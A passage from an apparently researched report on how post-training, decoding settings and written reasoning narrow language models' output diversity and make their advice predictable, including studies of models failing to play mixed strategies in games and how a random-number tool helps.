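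*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The paper points out that the exponential factor is never zero, so every answer the starting model could give remains possible after training. But a possible answer can still be extremely rare. If β were 0.01 in the three-city example, the model would recommend Bristol about once in 650 million replies, and the rival could safely ignore it.

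*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximizing expected reward. The KL penalty only opposes this pressure, so developers have to tune it carefully. Without a penalty, the optimum is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if it scores only slightly higher than the others. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* had already called the standard reinforcement learning objective flawed for language models for this reason.

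All of this describes the result of ideal training. Developers stop training before that point, and a neural network cannot adjust the probability of each answer independently of the others. The formula gives a good reason to expect narrowing, but measurements are needed to show how much occurs.

### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that even when raters have no reason to prefer Leeds to Bristol, a reward gap that tuning can amplify tends to appear. They attribute this to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text over equally good but less familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily processed text as more truthful.

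The paper models the reward as the true quality of an answer plus α × log π₀(*y*), where π₀ is the base model's probability and α is the strength of the bias. The base model's probability serves as a measure of how typical a text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π(*y*) proportional to π₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

If all the answers are equally good, only the power changes their shares. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6, and the starting shares of 40%, 30% and 30% become 74%, 13% and 13%. Leeds gains share only because it was already the most familiar answer. The calculation is the same as lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers and training builds the result into the model.

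Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the correctness and helpfulness of replies separately. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 with one base model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another. An increase of one standard deviation in the typicality gap between two replies raised the odds that raters would favour the more typical one by 42–47%.

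These estimates do not show how far RLHF would narrow a particular answer. The researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 cannot be put directly into the exponent. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality, so a rater who prefers the conventional one may be rewarding clarity rather than showing bias.

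A broader check in the same paper found a weaker pattern. Across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred reply the higher probability 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In one of those datasets, GPT-4 judged the replies instead of people. Such a slight preference would hardly matter if training copied it in proportion, but a small β can magnify it many times.

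### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The most detailed measurements come from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these copies, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks covering summarizing, programming, mathematics and other reasoning, following instructions, creative writing, and questions on which people's values differ. They generated 16 replies to each prompt, used a separate network to turn each reply into a list of numbers that is similar for replies with similar meanings, and averaged the distance between pairs of replies.

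Olmo 3 has three lineages, all from the same base model:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers followed.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources.
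- **RL-Zero** models skipped fine-tuning and DPO, and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the change at each stage, averaged over the tasks, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
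| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think lineage, supervised fine-tuning caused almost all of the loss in output diversity, leaving little for preference tuning to remove. A model trained to predict examples from two similar models will have about as much variety as those examples.

DPO mattered more in the Instruct lineage, where it removed more diversity than fine-tuning on six of the 15 tasks, including two of the three summarizing tasks. On average, though, fine-tuning accounted for the larger loss there too. The Instruct figure for fine-tuning requires caution because that stage began from the fine-tuned Think model. Diversity rose during the stage from 38% of the base level to 62%. The broader examples may have restored some variety, but retraining a narrow model on any new data might have done the same.

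The reinforcement learning results fit the formula less well. Olmo's reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, so ideal training would have concentrated the model's output on the highest-scoring answers, yet it removed little diversity and even restored some in the Think lineage. Training may have stopped far from the optimum, or several kinds of answer may have earned the same reward. On grade-school mathematics, however, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct model's diversity by 37 points in a single stage. RL-Zero kept its variety but was only 50–61% accurate on the same problems, compared with 93% for Think.

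Karouzos and colleagues also estimated that the effective number of different answers among the 16 replies fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. On creative writing it fell from 6.9 to 2.6, and on grade-school mathematics the Think model had only 1.3. But on creative writing in the Think lineage, a measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the differences in meaning shrank by more than half.

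An effective number of 1.8 cannot be converted into a modal share. It would fit two completely different answers given about 72% and 28% of the time, but it would also fit many answers that partly overlap. The measure can also miss a difference in the city recommended, which is the one difference that matters to a rival. Two long replies that shared every argument about rents and footfall but recommended different cities would count as nearly identical. Olmo's results are therefore good evidence that post-training makes replies more alike, but weaker evidence about how often a model would pick Leeds.

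### Reasoning, and the removal of wrong answers

Written reasoning might push a model towards one answer. To test this, the researchers gave the Think models an empty block where their reasoning would normally go, so that they answered at once. On 12 of the 15 tasks, the diversity of the final Think model's answers fell, or rose by less than a quarter. On one set of programming problems it fell by about half. Accuracy fell sharply on hard problems, for instance from 51% to 20% in geometry. The researchers conclude that the narrowing comes from the model's parameters, not from reasoning before it answers.

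They also state that suppressing the reasoning did not recover diversity on any task, but their results for summarizing contradict this. For summaries of Reddit posts, the base model scored 0.353 on that measure, while the final Think model scored 0.161 with reasoning and 0.323 without it. Diversity also rose substantially on the other two summarizing tasks. But the summaries got worse, so some of the recovered variety may be bad writing.

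A loss of diversity is harmless if only wrong answers disappear. The researchers compared the diversity of all replies with the diversity of correct ones on six tasks with checkable answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost diversity on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that the base model mostly failed, and the rest came from removing errors. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for around 60% of the loss in mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions, such as limits on length or format.

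An advisor should also stop giving some answers. In the game with one plane and three targets, the best plan never attacks the least valuable target, so a model that learned to stop recommending it would give better advice and be no easier to exploit. Narrowing is harmful when it occurs among the options that the best plan does use. Olmo's tasks cannot show how much of this harmful narrowing occurs in strategic advice, because a program can't check whether a recommendation such as Leeds is correct.

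Value-laden questions come closer to that situation. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, both finished lineages kept only 22% of the base model's diversity. A GPT-4.1 mini judge still preferred their replies over the base model's more than 90% of the time.

### Training towards one side

A narrow default would matter less if clients could easily move the model away from it by describing what they want. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training weakens this ability, which they call steerability. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values, such as putting personal choice first or putting the group's interests first.

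The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of each of six such contrasts. They used supervised fine-tuning on all three models, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They left work and family out of the training questions to test whether the effect spread to those areas.

Preference tuning narrowed what the models recommended. After a small fraction of one pass through the training data, the fine-tuned models, including those that had originally leaned the other way, chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions. They then increasingly chose it even when the prompt described the opposite principle and told them to follow it. With RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made this loss of steerability worse. The loss came later in free-form answers, where some models could for a time still argue for a side they no longer chose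 from a list.

Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Usually, a model that failed to follow the other principle also failed to recognize which of the two actions expressed it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost steerability and mostly preserved the default, so a developer could repair steerability separately.

Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training one-sided and do not claim it represents commercial models, which developers train on many goals at once. Their questions also tested principles rather than facts about a company. Even so, the result is relevant to how much an opponent needs to know. If the managing director asks for a cautious plan and gets the same recommendation as everyone else, the rival can predict the advice without knowing that the director asked for caution.

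### How much of this is RLHF's fault?

RLHF pushes models toward less diverse answers. Maximizing reward favours whichever answer scores slightly higher, and a weak penalty for departing from the original model lets that advantage grow. Raters' preference for the familiar can create the advantage even when the answer is no better. But RLHF is only part of the reason finished models repeat themselves, because other stages of training also contribute.

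Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model more, as it did in the Think lineage, but it doesn't have to. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuned models can have too much or too little variety, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning can raise or lower variety towards the desired level. The result depends largely on whether the training examples contain the variety the developer wants.

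The Olmo results don't rule out preference tuning as a cause of narrowing either. The two models that wrote Think's training examples had already been post-trained, so some of the narrowness Olmo learned from them may have begun there. Neither lineage went through RLHF. Both used DPO for preference tuning, and some of the Instruct comparisons came from a GPT model instead of people. This work doesn't measure how much diversity RLHF with human raters removes from a current commercial advisor, and a client who learns that a developer has replaced RLHF with another method still knows little about how predictable the advice will be.

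## Do sampling settings and reasoning change how predictable a model is?

Training fixes a model's probabilities, but a separate program turns them into a reply, and the method it uses can change how often the client gets each answer. Suppose a model recommends Leeds in 60% of its replies and Bristol in the other 40% under plain sampling at a temperature of 1. Most of the common methods either keep Leeds at 60% or raise its share.

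### From 60% towards certainty

Greedy decoding, which programmers get by setting the temperature to 0, always picks the most likely next token. If replies are identical up to the name of the city, greedy decoding recommends Leeds every time. If they differ earlier, the most likely opening words might lead to Bristol instead, but the same prompt would still produce the same city each time.

A low temperature has a milder effect. At 0.5, odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 4, and Leeds's share rises to 69%.

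The top-k and top-p settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. A top-p of 0.95 keeps both cities, while a top-p of 0.6 leaves only Leeds. Developers often combine these settings. For Qwen3, an open model, the recommended values when it reasons are a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95, according to *DoubtLess* (2026). Together they would raise the probability of Leeds to 66%, entirely because of the temperature.

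In majority voting, a program collects several complete replies and returns the most common verdict. If each reply has a 60% chance of recommending Leeds, Leeds wins the vote 79% of the time with 15 replies and about 98% of the time with 101. A managing director who asks the chatbot three times and goes with the majority is doing the same thing by hand, and will get Leeds 65% of the time. Voting improves accuracy when one answer is correct and the model usually finds it, but when two cities are equally good, it only makes the advice easier to predict.

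Best-of-n selection also collects several replies, but a scoring model picks one. If it always scores replies that recommend Leeds higher, the client hears Bristol only when every reply recommends it, which happens 2.6% of the time with four replies. If it always scores Bristol higher, the client hears Leeds only 13% of the time. In that case, a rival that queried the model without the scorer would prepare for the wrong city.

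| Method | Replies that recommend Leeds |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% |
| Greedy decoding, if replies first differ at the city | 100% |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 60% |
| Majority vote of 15 | 79% |
| Best of 4, scorer prefers Leeds | 97% |
| Best of 4, scorer prefers Bristol | 13% |

### Who controls the settings?

Programmers have less control over sampling than they used to. Anthropic instructs them to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k when they call Claude Fable 5.2, and some values produce an error. Moonshot AI does not let them change temperature or top-p on Kimi K2.6. A programmer in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quotes an OpenAI error message that allows only the default temperature of 1. Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as an exception when its reasoning is set to "none".

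Fixed settings help the rival slightly, because its hundred conversations run at the same temperature as the client's. But a client or a software company can still add a majority vote or a scorer, which the rival can't see.

### Why raising the temperature often fails

Raising the temperature makes advice much less predictable only when the options are close in probability. Researchers measure the gap between two options in nats, the difference between the natural logarithms of their probabilities. With a gap of 2 nats, a model choosing between two options picks the likelier one 88% of the time. A temperature of 2 halves the gap and lowers that share to 73%. If the gap is 14 nats, the odds are about 1.2 million to 1. Halving it still leaves odds of about 1,100 to 1, so a rival could still ignore the less likely option.

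A high temperature also makes nonsense more likely. Suppose a vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens that make no sense in the reply, each with a probability of one in a billion at a temperature of 1. Their combined probability is then 0.01%. At a temperature of 2 it rises to about 69%, which leaves 31% for the two cities.

Top-k or top-p would remove the nonsense in this example, because both cities rank above it. But Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found across 14 models that sensible and senseless tokens are mixed together below the top few, so any cutoff either loses good options or admits bad ones. They also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, these losses multiply with each token at which the reply could branch. When they asked a model to name a random US state, though, a cutoff set to the number of valid tokens kept all of them and no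 others. Temperature is therefore most likely to work when the model chooses from a short list, such as Leeds and Bristol, and the gap is small.

A high temperature has more chances to introduce errors in a long reply. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports 27.4% accuracy for six models on competition mathematics at a temperature of 1.3 with a top-p of 0.95. A different cutoff rule kept accuracy at about 40%, the same as at a temperature of 1. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that at a temperature of about 1.9, a model's output was as varied as its training text, but the mix of continuations was different and the quality was worse.

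*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that higher temperatures substantially reduced collapse onto single answers to survey questions but produced more invalid responses. In the Olmo 3 comparison, Karouzos and colleagues found that lower temperatures cut the base model's diversity by 11%, far less than the 62% lost during the Think model's fine-tuning.

### Asking for a random answer

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured how large these gaps can be. They mostly used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, at a temperature of 1, and made 200 separate calls for each task. When they told it to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it answered A all 200 times, and when they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. Across six tasks that called for varied answers, the most common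 answer made up 94% to 100% of responses. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

In the 70/30 task, the gap between the two options was 14.75 nats, compared with 6.5 when the prompt left out the percentages, so asking for a mixture made the model more certain. Jang and colleagues calculate that recovering a 70/30 split from a 14-nat gap would take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. In the task with the smallest gap, 3.75 nats, a temperature of 2 would lower the odds from about 43:1 to 6.5:1.

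The model could accurately describe the probabilities the researchers wanted, but its individual answers didn't follow them. Its average error across five tasks was 0.03 when it described the probabilities in a single call and 0.52 when it produced one answer at a time. The error is the share of probability that would have to move between options to match the target.

Survey questions are closer to advice, because the prompt doesn't specify what mixture of answers to produce. The researchers described a person in one sentence, with details such as age, income and party, and asked the model how that person would answer an opinion question on a five-point scale. They repeated this 50 times for each of 100 combinations of person and question. The model gave the same answer every time for 57 combinations, and more than 90% of the time for 80. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 barely reduced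 the average error against real survey results, from 0.479 to 0.463 on a set of 13 questions.

Rewording the question and reordering its options increased the variety of answers about six times as much as the higher temperature did. Changes to spacing, punctuation and introductory phrases had almost no effect. A rival that doesn't know how the client worded the question or ordered its options may therefore predict less well than these figures suggest.

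The comparison with base models supports the view that post-training reduces output diversity. The table shows the average error on five tasks that specified a mixture. The base models' prompts began with three worked examples, since these models don't reliably follow instructions alone.

| Model family | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
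| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Further training on code, without instruction tuning, left the Qwen model's error at 0.17. In OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. DPO raised the error about as much as fine-tuning did, unlike in the Think lineage of Olmo 3.

Newer models differ widely in how predictable they are. GPT-5.4 gave its most common number from 1 to 100 in only 11% of calls, and in the 70/30 task its most common answer made up 77% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in every call and never varied its answer in the 70/30 task. A client can't assume that a pattern found in one model will hold for another model or for the next release.

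### When the model reasons first

Most current advisors write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning usually determines the answer. Suppose the reasoning favours Leeds in 60% of replies and Bristol in 40%, and the final token matches it 99.9% of the time. Doubling the temperature for that token alone lowers the match rate to about 97%, and Leeds's overall share falls only from 60% to 59%. Changing these shares much requires adding randomness to the reasoning, where an unlikely token can also lead to a mistake.

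*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, found no significant difference between a temperature of 0 and the developers' recommended settings in any of eleven models. With reasoning turned on, models made the same choice as without it on 90–97% of items. This fits the Olmo 3 test, where suppressing the reasoning mostly failed to restore diversity. In *GYROval*, a classifier that read only the reasoning predicted the choice 85% of the time.

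Reasoning can also favour whichever answer the model reaches first. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave six open models puzzles and planning problems with two to six valid solutions and told them that any solution was acceptable. On every task a model could handle, it returned one solution far more often than if it had chosen evenly among them. On one set of puzzles, the answers often matched those of a simple search that fills in the most restricted item first and tries values in the order listed. Hou and Tang use this search only to predict answers and do not claim that the models compute them that way.

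If a model stops at the first solution it finds, raising the temperature slightly mostly preserves the order in which it searches. Adding 0.25 to the temperature broadened the answers to the same puzzles by only 2 to 7 percentage points, and a larger increase left two of the three models tested with almost no valid answers. In a meeting-scheduling task, the earliest feasible time predicted the usual answer for five of the six models. An opponent that knows this rule and the participants' calendars could often predict the meeting time without querying a model.

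### Fine-tuning on board games

Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, studied noughts and crosses and three variants because a program can work out which moves are best. They sampled eight moves from their main model, Qwen3-8B, in each of 200 positions per game. They measured variety by entropy, which is 0 bits if the model always makes the same move and 2 bits if it uses four moves equally often.

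Some loss of entropy is unavoidable when a player improves, since good players avoid bad moves. The researchers calculated how much variety a player could keep. In a position with *n* legal moves, *k* of them best, a player that picks a best move with probability *p* has an entropy of at most

h(*p*) + *p* log₂ *k* + (1 − *p*) log₂(*n* − *k*)

where h(*p*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. Take a position with six legal moves, four of them equally good. Random play has an entropy of 2.6 bits, and a perfect player can still have 2 bits by using the four good moves equally often. Perfect play therefore costs only 0.6 bits, but a model that always makes the same good move loses all 2.6.

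The fine-tuned models lost much more variety than they had to. Training on one best move per position improved accuracy, but entropy fell sharply in the first few passes through the data, often well before accuracy was high. Training on all the best moves kept more variety, but without reasoning the model was often less accurate. With reasoning, it matched the accuracy of single-move training on familiar positions and kept substantially more entropy.

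Reasoning lowered entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in the other three the model was already almost deterministic. Accuracy improved substantially only in ordinary noughts and crosses. Sha and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a weak preference and repeatedly justifies it, but they did not test this explanation. Raising the temperature helped the fine-tuned model only about an eighth as much as it helped the original. Automatically improving the prompt also narrowed play. Against one fixed opponent, the number of different games in 200 fell from 96 to 6.

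None of these games requires a mixed strategy, because both players see the whole board and nothing happens by chance. A perfect player can make the same move every time without being exploitable. But the fine-tuned models were not perfect, and a model that repeats a mistake can keep losing the same way. The study shows that training can remove good options without improving accuracy. In a game like the convoy's choice among four equal roads, the same narrowing would make a model easier to exploit, but the researchers did not test such a game.

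### Different words, same city

Randomness in a model's replies protects a client only if it changes the recommended action. The total entropy of the replies is the entropy of the action plus the average entropy of the wording given the action. If a model always recommends Leeds, in one of 1,000 equally likely wordings, its replies have about 10 bits of entropy, and a rival can still predict the action every time. If it recommends Leeds 60% of the time and Bristol 40%, with one fixed sentence for each, its replies have less than 1 bit of entropy, but the rival's best guess, Leeds, is wrong 40% of the time.

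A higher temperature can add superficial variety. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) examined this in programming by comparing the structure of correct programs, ignoring details such as variable names. At a temperature of 2.6, a model solved 91% of the problems at least once in 100 attempts, its best result at any temperature. But the average structural difference between its correct programs was only 0.175, compared with 0.264 for a version trained to avoid repeating itself, and no temperature closed that gap.

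## Can language models play mixed strategies?

Playing a mixed strategy takes two skills. A planner who faces the three unequal roads has to work out that the convoy should use the valley, bridge and mountain roads with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The planner then has to draw a road each morning in those proportions, with no pattern that an observer could learn. A planner with only one of these skills is exploitable, whether they draw randomly using the wrong probabilities or calculate the right ones and then take the valley road every day because it has the largest share.

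Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split but not produce one. Their tests covered only sampling and involved no opponent. A game requires a model to choose the probabilities as well as sample from them, and language models have trouble with both without outside help.

### An opponent that sees the odds

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three of the four post-trained versions came from successive stages of Tulu 3, an open recipe that applies supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's own Llama-Instruct.

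Each model played rock-paper-scissors and a form of hide-and-seek in which it picked a hiding place and the opponent searched one place. The opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and countered the most likely one. It did not plan further ahead. The table gives each model's net score, the percentage of rounds it won minus the percentage it lost.

| Version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
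|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, fine-tuning only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best in every column but fell well short of equilibrium. In hide-and-seek, the opponent found the larger base model in 24.5% of rounds and the larger Llama-Instruct in 69%. Against a player that used all the hiding places equally often, it would have succeeded in 14.3% of rounds. Because the hiding places were equally good, the formula for four equal roads applies and gives exploitabilities of about 0.10 for the base model and 0.55 for Llama-Instruct.

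In the Tulu rows, the post-training stage that caused the most loss varied with the task, as it had varied between the Olmo 3 lineages. In hide-and-seek, supervised fine-tuning caused a larger loss than DPO at both model sizes (45 points against 36 for the larger model). In rock-paper-scissors, DPO caused about twice as much loss as fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added at most five points of loss in any column.

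Post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no consistent pattern. An opponent could exploit this without seeing the model's probabilities, by betting more on its best guess after rounds the model had won or tied.

These models date from 2024, and the opponent could read their probabilities directly. A company's rival would usually have to estimate a chatbot's probabilities from a surrogate model. A base model is not a practical alternative, since West and Potts found that the less predictable versions tended to score worse on standard tests of ability.

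### Asking for 49%

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, so the models did not have to choose the probabilities themselves. They sent each request 100 times. When they asked for "1" 45% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it twice in 100 replies. At 49%, models answered "0" almost every time, and just above 50% they switched to "1". Seven other models behaved similarly, and raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the highest setting allowed, had essentially no effect.

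A stated percentage even overrode strong biases. When asked to choose between "sun" and "moon" with equal probability, Gemini favoured "sun", particularly when that word came first. But when the requested share of "sun" dropped to 49%, Gemini stopped choosing it.

Asking for several answers in one reply improved the totals, because the models corrected for what they had already written. But the counts within each reply became too regular. With a target of 15% and ten answers per reply, most models gave exactly one "1" in the great majority of replies. Independent draws would give exactly one only about a third of the time.

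In a task from genetics, the models had to calculate the probability themselves. A fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well, and earlier fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times. To reproduce those proportions over many fragments, a model should assign 40% of them to A. All five models tested worked this out but almost always answered B.

Games made their behaviour less orderly. In one of Yang and Zhang's prompts, a start-up must choose between a luxury and an affordable product while a larger incumbent, which wants to drive it out of business, makes the same choice. The start-up's earnings are:

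| | Incumbent makes luxury | Incumbent makes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up makes luxury | $0 | $10 million |
| Start-up makes affordable | $15 million | $0 |

If the incumbent only wants to hold down the start-up's earnings, the start-up should choose luxury 60% of the time and affordable 40% of the time. It then averages $6 million whether the incumbent makes an affordable product (0.6 × $10 million) or a luxury one (0.4 × $15 million). A start-up that always makes the same choice earns nothing if the incumbent expects it.

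The models seldom tried to derive this solution. In a sample reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that the affordable product offered the bigger prize, reasoned that the incumbent would therefore block it, and chose luxury. The argument is plausible but stops at an arbitrary point, since an incumbent that gave Gemini the same prompt and got this reply would also make a luxury product. Across models, the choices did not vary in any regular way with the correct probability. Yang and Zhang had found the models better at deriving the right strategy in a nearly identical game about matching coins, so the business story seems to have made the structure harder for them to recognize.

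### When one player's prize grows

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested the two skills separately on six models current in November 2026. The open models were Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The commercial models were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, none of which was its developer's strongest.

The game is a lopsided version of matching pennies. With a base prize of $100, the players earn these amounts, Row's first:

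| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | *k* × $100, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

Foster set *k* to 2, 4 or 8. Raising *k* makes Top more attractive to Row, but Row's equilibrium mix stays the same because it has to keep Column indifferent between Left and Right, and Column's earnings don't depend on *k*. If Row plays Top half the time, Column averages $150 from either choice. Column's mix must also keep Row indifferent between Top and Bottom. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Top earns Row an average of *kq* + (1 − *q*) hundred dollars and Bottom earns *q* + 2(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* = 1/*k*. So as *k* rises from 2 to 8, Column should cut Left from 50% to 12.5% while Row changes nothing, as with the sentry and the officer.

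The prompt described a single choice against "another participant" and listed what both players would earn. It gave the actions neutral letters and did not mention equilibrium or randomizing. Twelve versions varied the letters and their order. These are the results when the models reasoned before answering:

| | Row picks Top, *k* = 4 | Row picks Top, *k* = 8 | Column picks Left, *k* = 4 | Column picks Left, *k* = 8 |
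|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |

All six models favored the option with their own larger prize, as people do. The game comes from a 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in which 96% of human subjects in Row's position chose Top when the prize was largest. The models may resemble people partly because their training data included this research. At *k* = 4 and a $100 base prize, 42% of Gemini's replies as Row named Goeree or Holt, either in the answer or in the developer's summary of its reasoning.

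The habit is expensive for whoever follows the advice. At *k* = 8, Row earns $187.50 on average in equilibrium, but only $100 if Row always chooses Top and Column, knowing this, chooses Right. Column's earnings rise from $150 to $200, so Row loses more than Column gains.

Reasoning made some models worse at playing mixed strategies. When answering immediately at *k* = 8, Qwen3.8 chose Top 65% of the time and Nemotron 55%. With reasoning, both chose it more than 95% of the time. Raising the temperature for immediate answers moved choices towards an equal split, even when the correct split was unequal. For Gemma 4 as Column at *k* = 8, it raised the share of Left from 28% to 32%, further from the correct 12.5%.

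### Working out the mix, then picking one action

To see how the models reached their choices, Foster read a random sample of 68 replies. In all the sampled replies from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku, the model tried to calculate the equilibrium mix, and all the results were correct except three of Haiku's. The replies then gave reasons for choosing a single action. Column replies that chose Right cited its larger share of the mix. Those that chose Left often noted that both actions earned the same, and gave the players' higher combined earnings as the reason for choosing Left. One Gemma 4 reply said that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

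This is the indifference problem in practice. The argument fails because the same model makes the "one-time" choice for every client who asks, although it is hard to fault for a single decision, since the prompt gave the models no reason to suspect that anyone had studied them. Foster compared pairs of replies to identical prompts, treating each reply as if it came from a different client's conversation. When the models played Row at *k* = 8, the two replies agreed in 90% to 99% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50% in equilibrium.

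Gemini's predictions were also inconsistent across the two roles. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would play Top for the big prize, so it always played Right. If two companies took Gemini's advice on opposite sides of this game at *k* = 8, the one playing Column would win nearly every time.

### Even shares without randomness

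At *k* = 2, both players should split their choices evenly. Every model that reasoned came within about two percentage points of an even split, but only because each action was listed first in half the prompts. Gemma 4 as Row chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models did so in at least 96% of theirs. An opponent who knew the order in which a client had listed the options could have predicted the answer almost every time.

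Showing a model its own past choices has a similar effect. In a separate task with no opponent, Foster told the models to choose an action with a stated probability, ten times in a row, and showed them their earlier choices. At 50%, five of the six models came close to an even split by switching actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so an opponent who saw one choice could predict the next. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained each action exactly five times. Coin tosses would produce an exactly even split in about 12 of 48 sequences.

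When an action had a stated probability of one in three, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 treated that probability as a quota. Gemma 4 chose the action exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, and almost never on the first decision. An opponent could wait until the quota was filled and then expect the other action. The other four models mostly ignored the record and kept choosing the likelier action.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, saw the same thing in ordinary matching pennies, although their prompt stated that the equilibrium was 50/50. They had older open models play copies of themselves for 50 rounds. The three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, alternated between heads and tails, so they used each about equally often. For two of these models, both copies alternated in step at a temperature of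 0, so the player who wanted the coins to match won all 50 rounds, even though the loser chose heads exactly half the time. No model can randomize at a temperature of 0, but the alternation continued at 0.7.

### What a random-number tool repairs

Foster then gave the models an external randomizer, a function that returns a random number between 0 and 1. Foster told the models in the prompt that the tool was available, but let them decide whether to use it, how to turn a number into an action, and whether to follow the result.

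The tool nearly eliminated errors in drawing actions at random. When the prompt stated the probabilities, all six models used the tool in at least 99% of decisions. Their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what a perfect randomizer would show in samples of that size. Without the tool, reasoning models had chosen the more probable action in nearly every reply, whatever the stated probabilities.

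In the game, the models had to recognise that they needed the tool. The first two columns of the table describe play as Row at *k* = 8, where the equilibrium strategy is to choose Top 50% of the time. The last two show how much an informed opponent could earn above its equilibrium earnings, averaged over both roles and every prize level.

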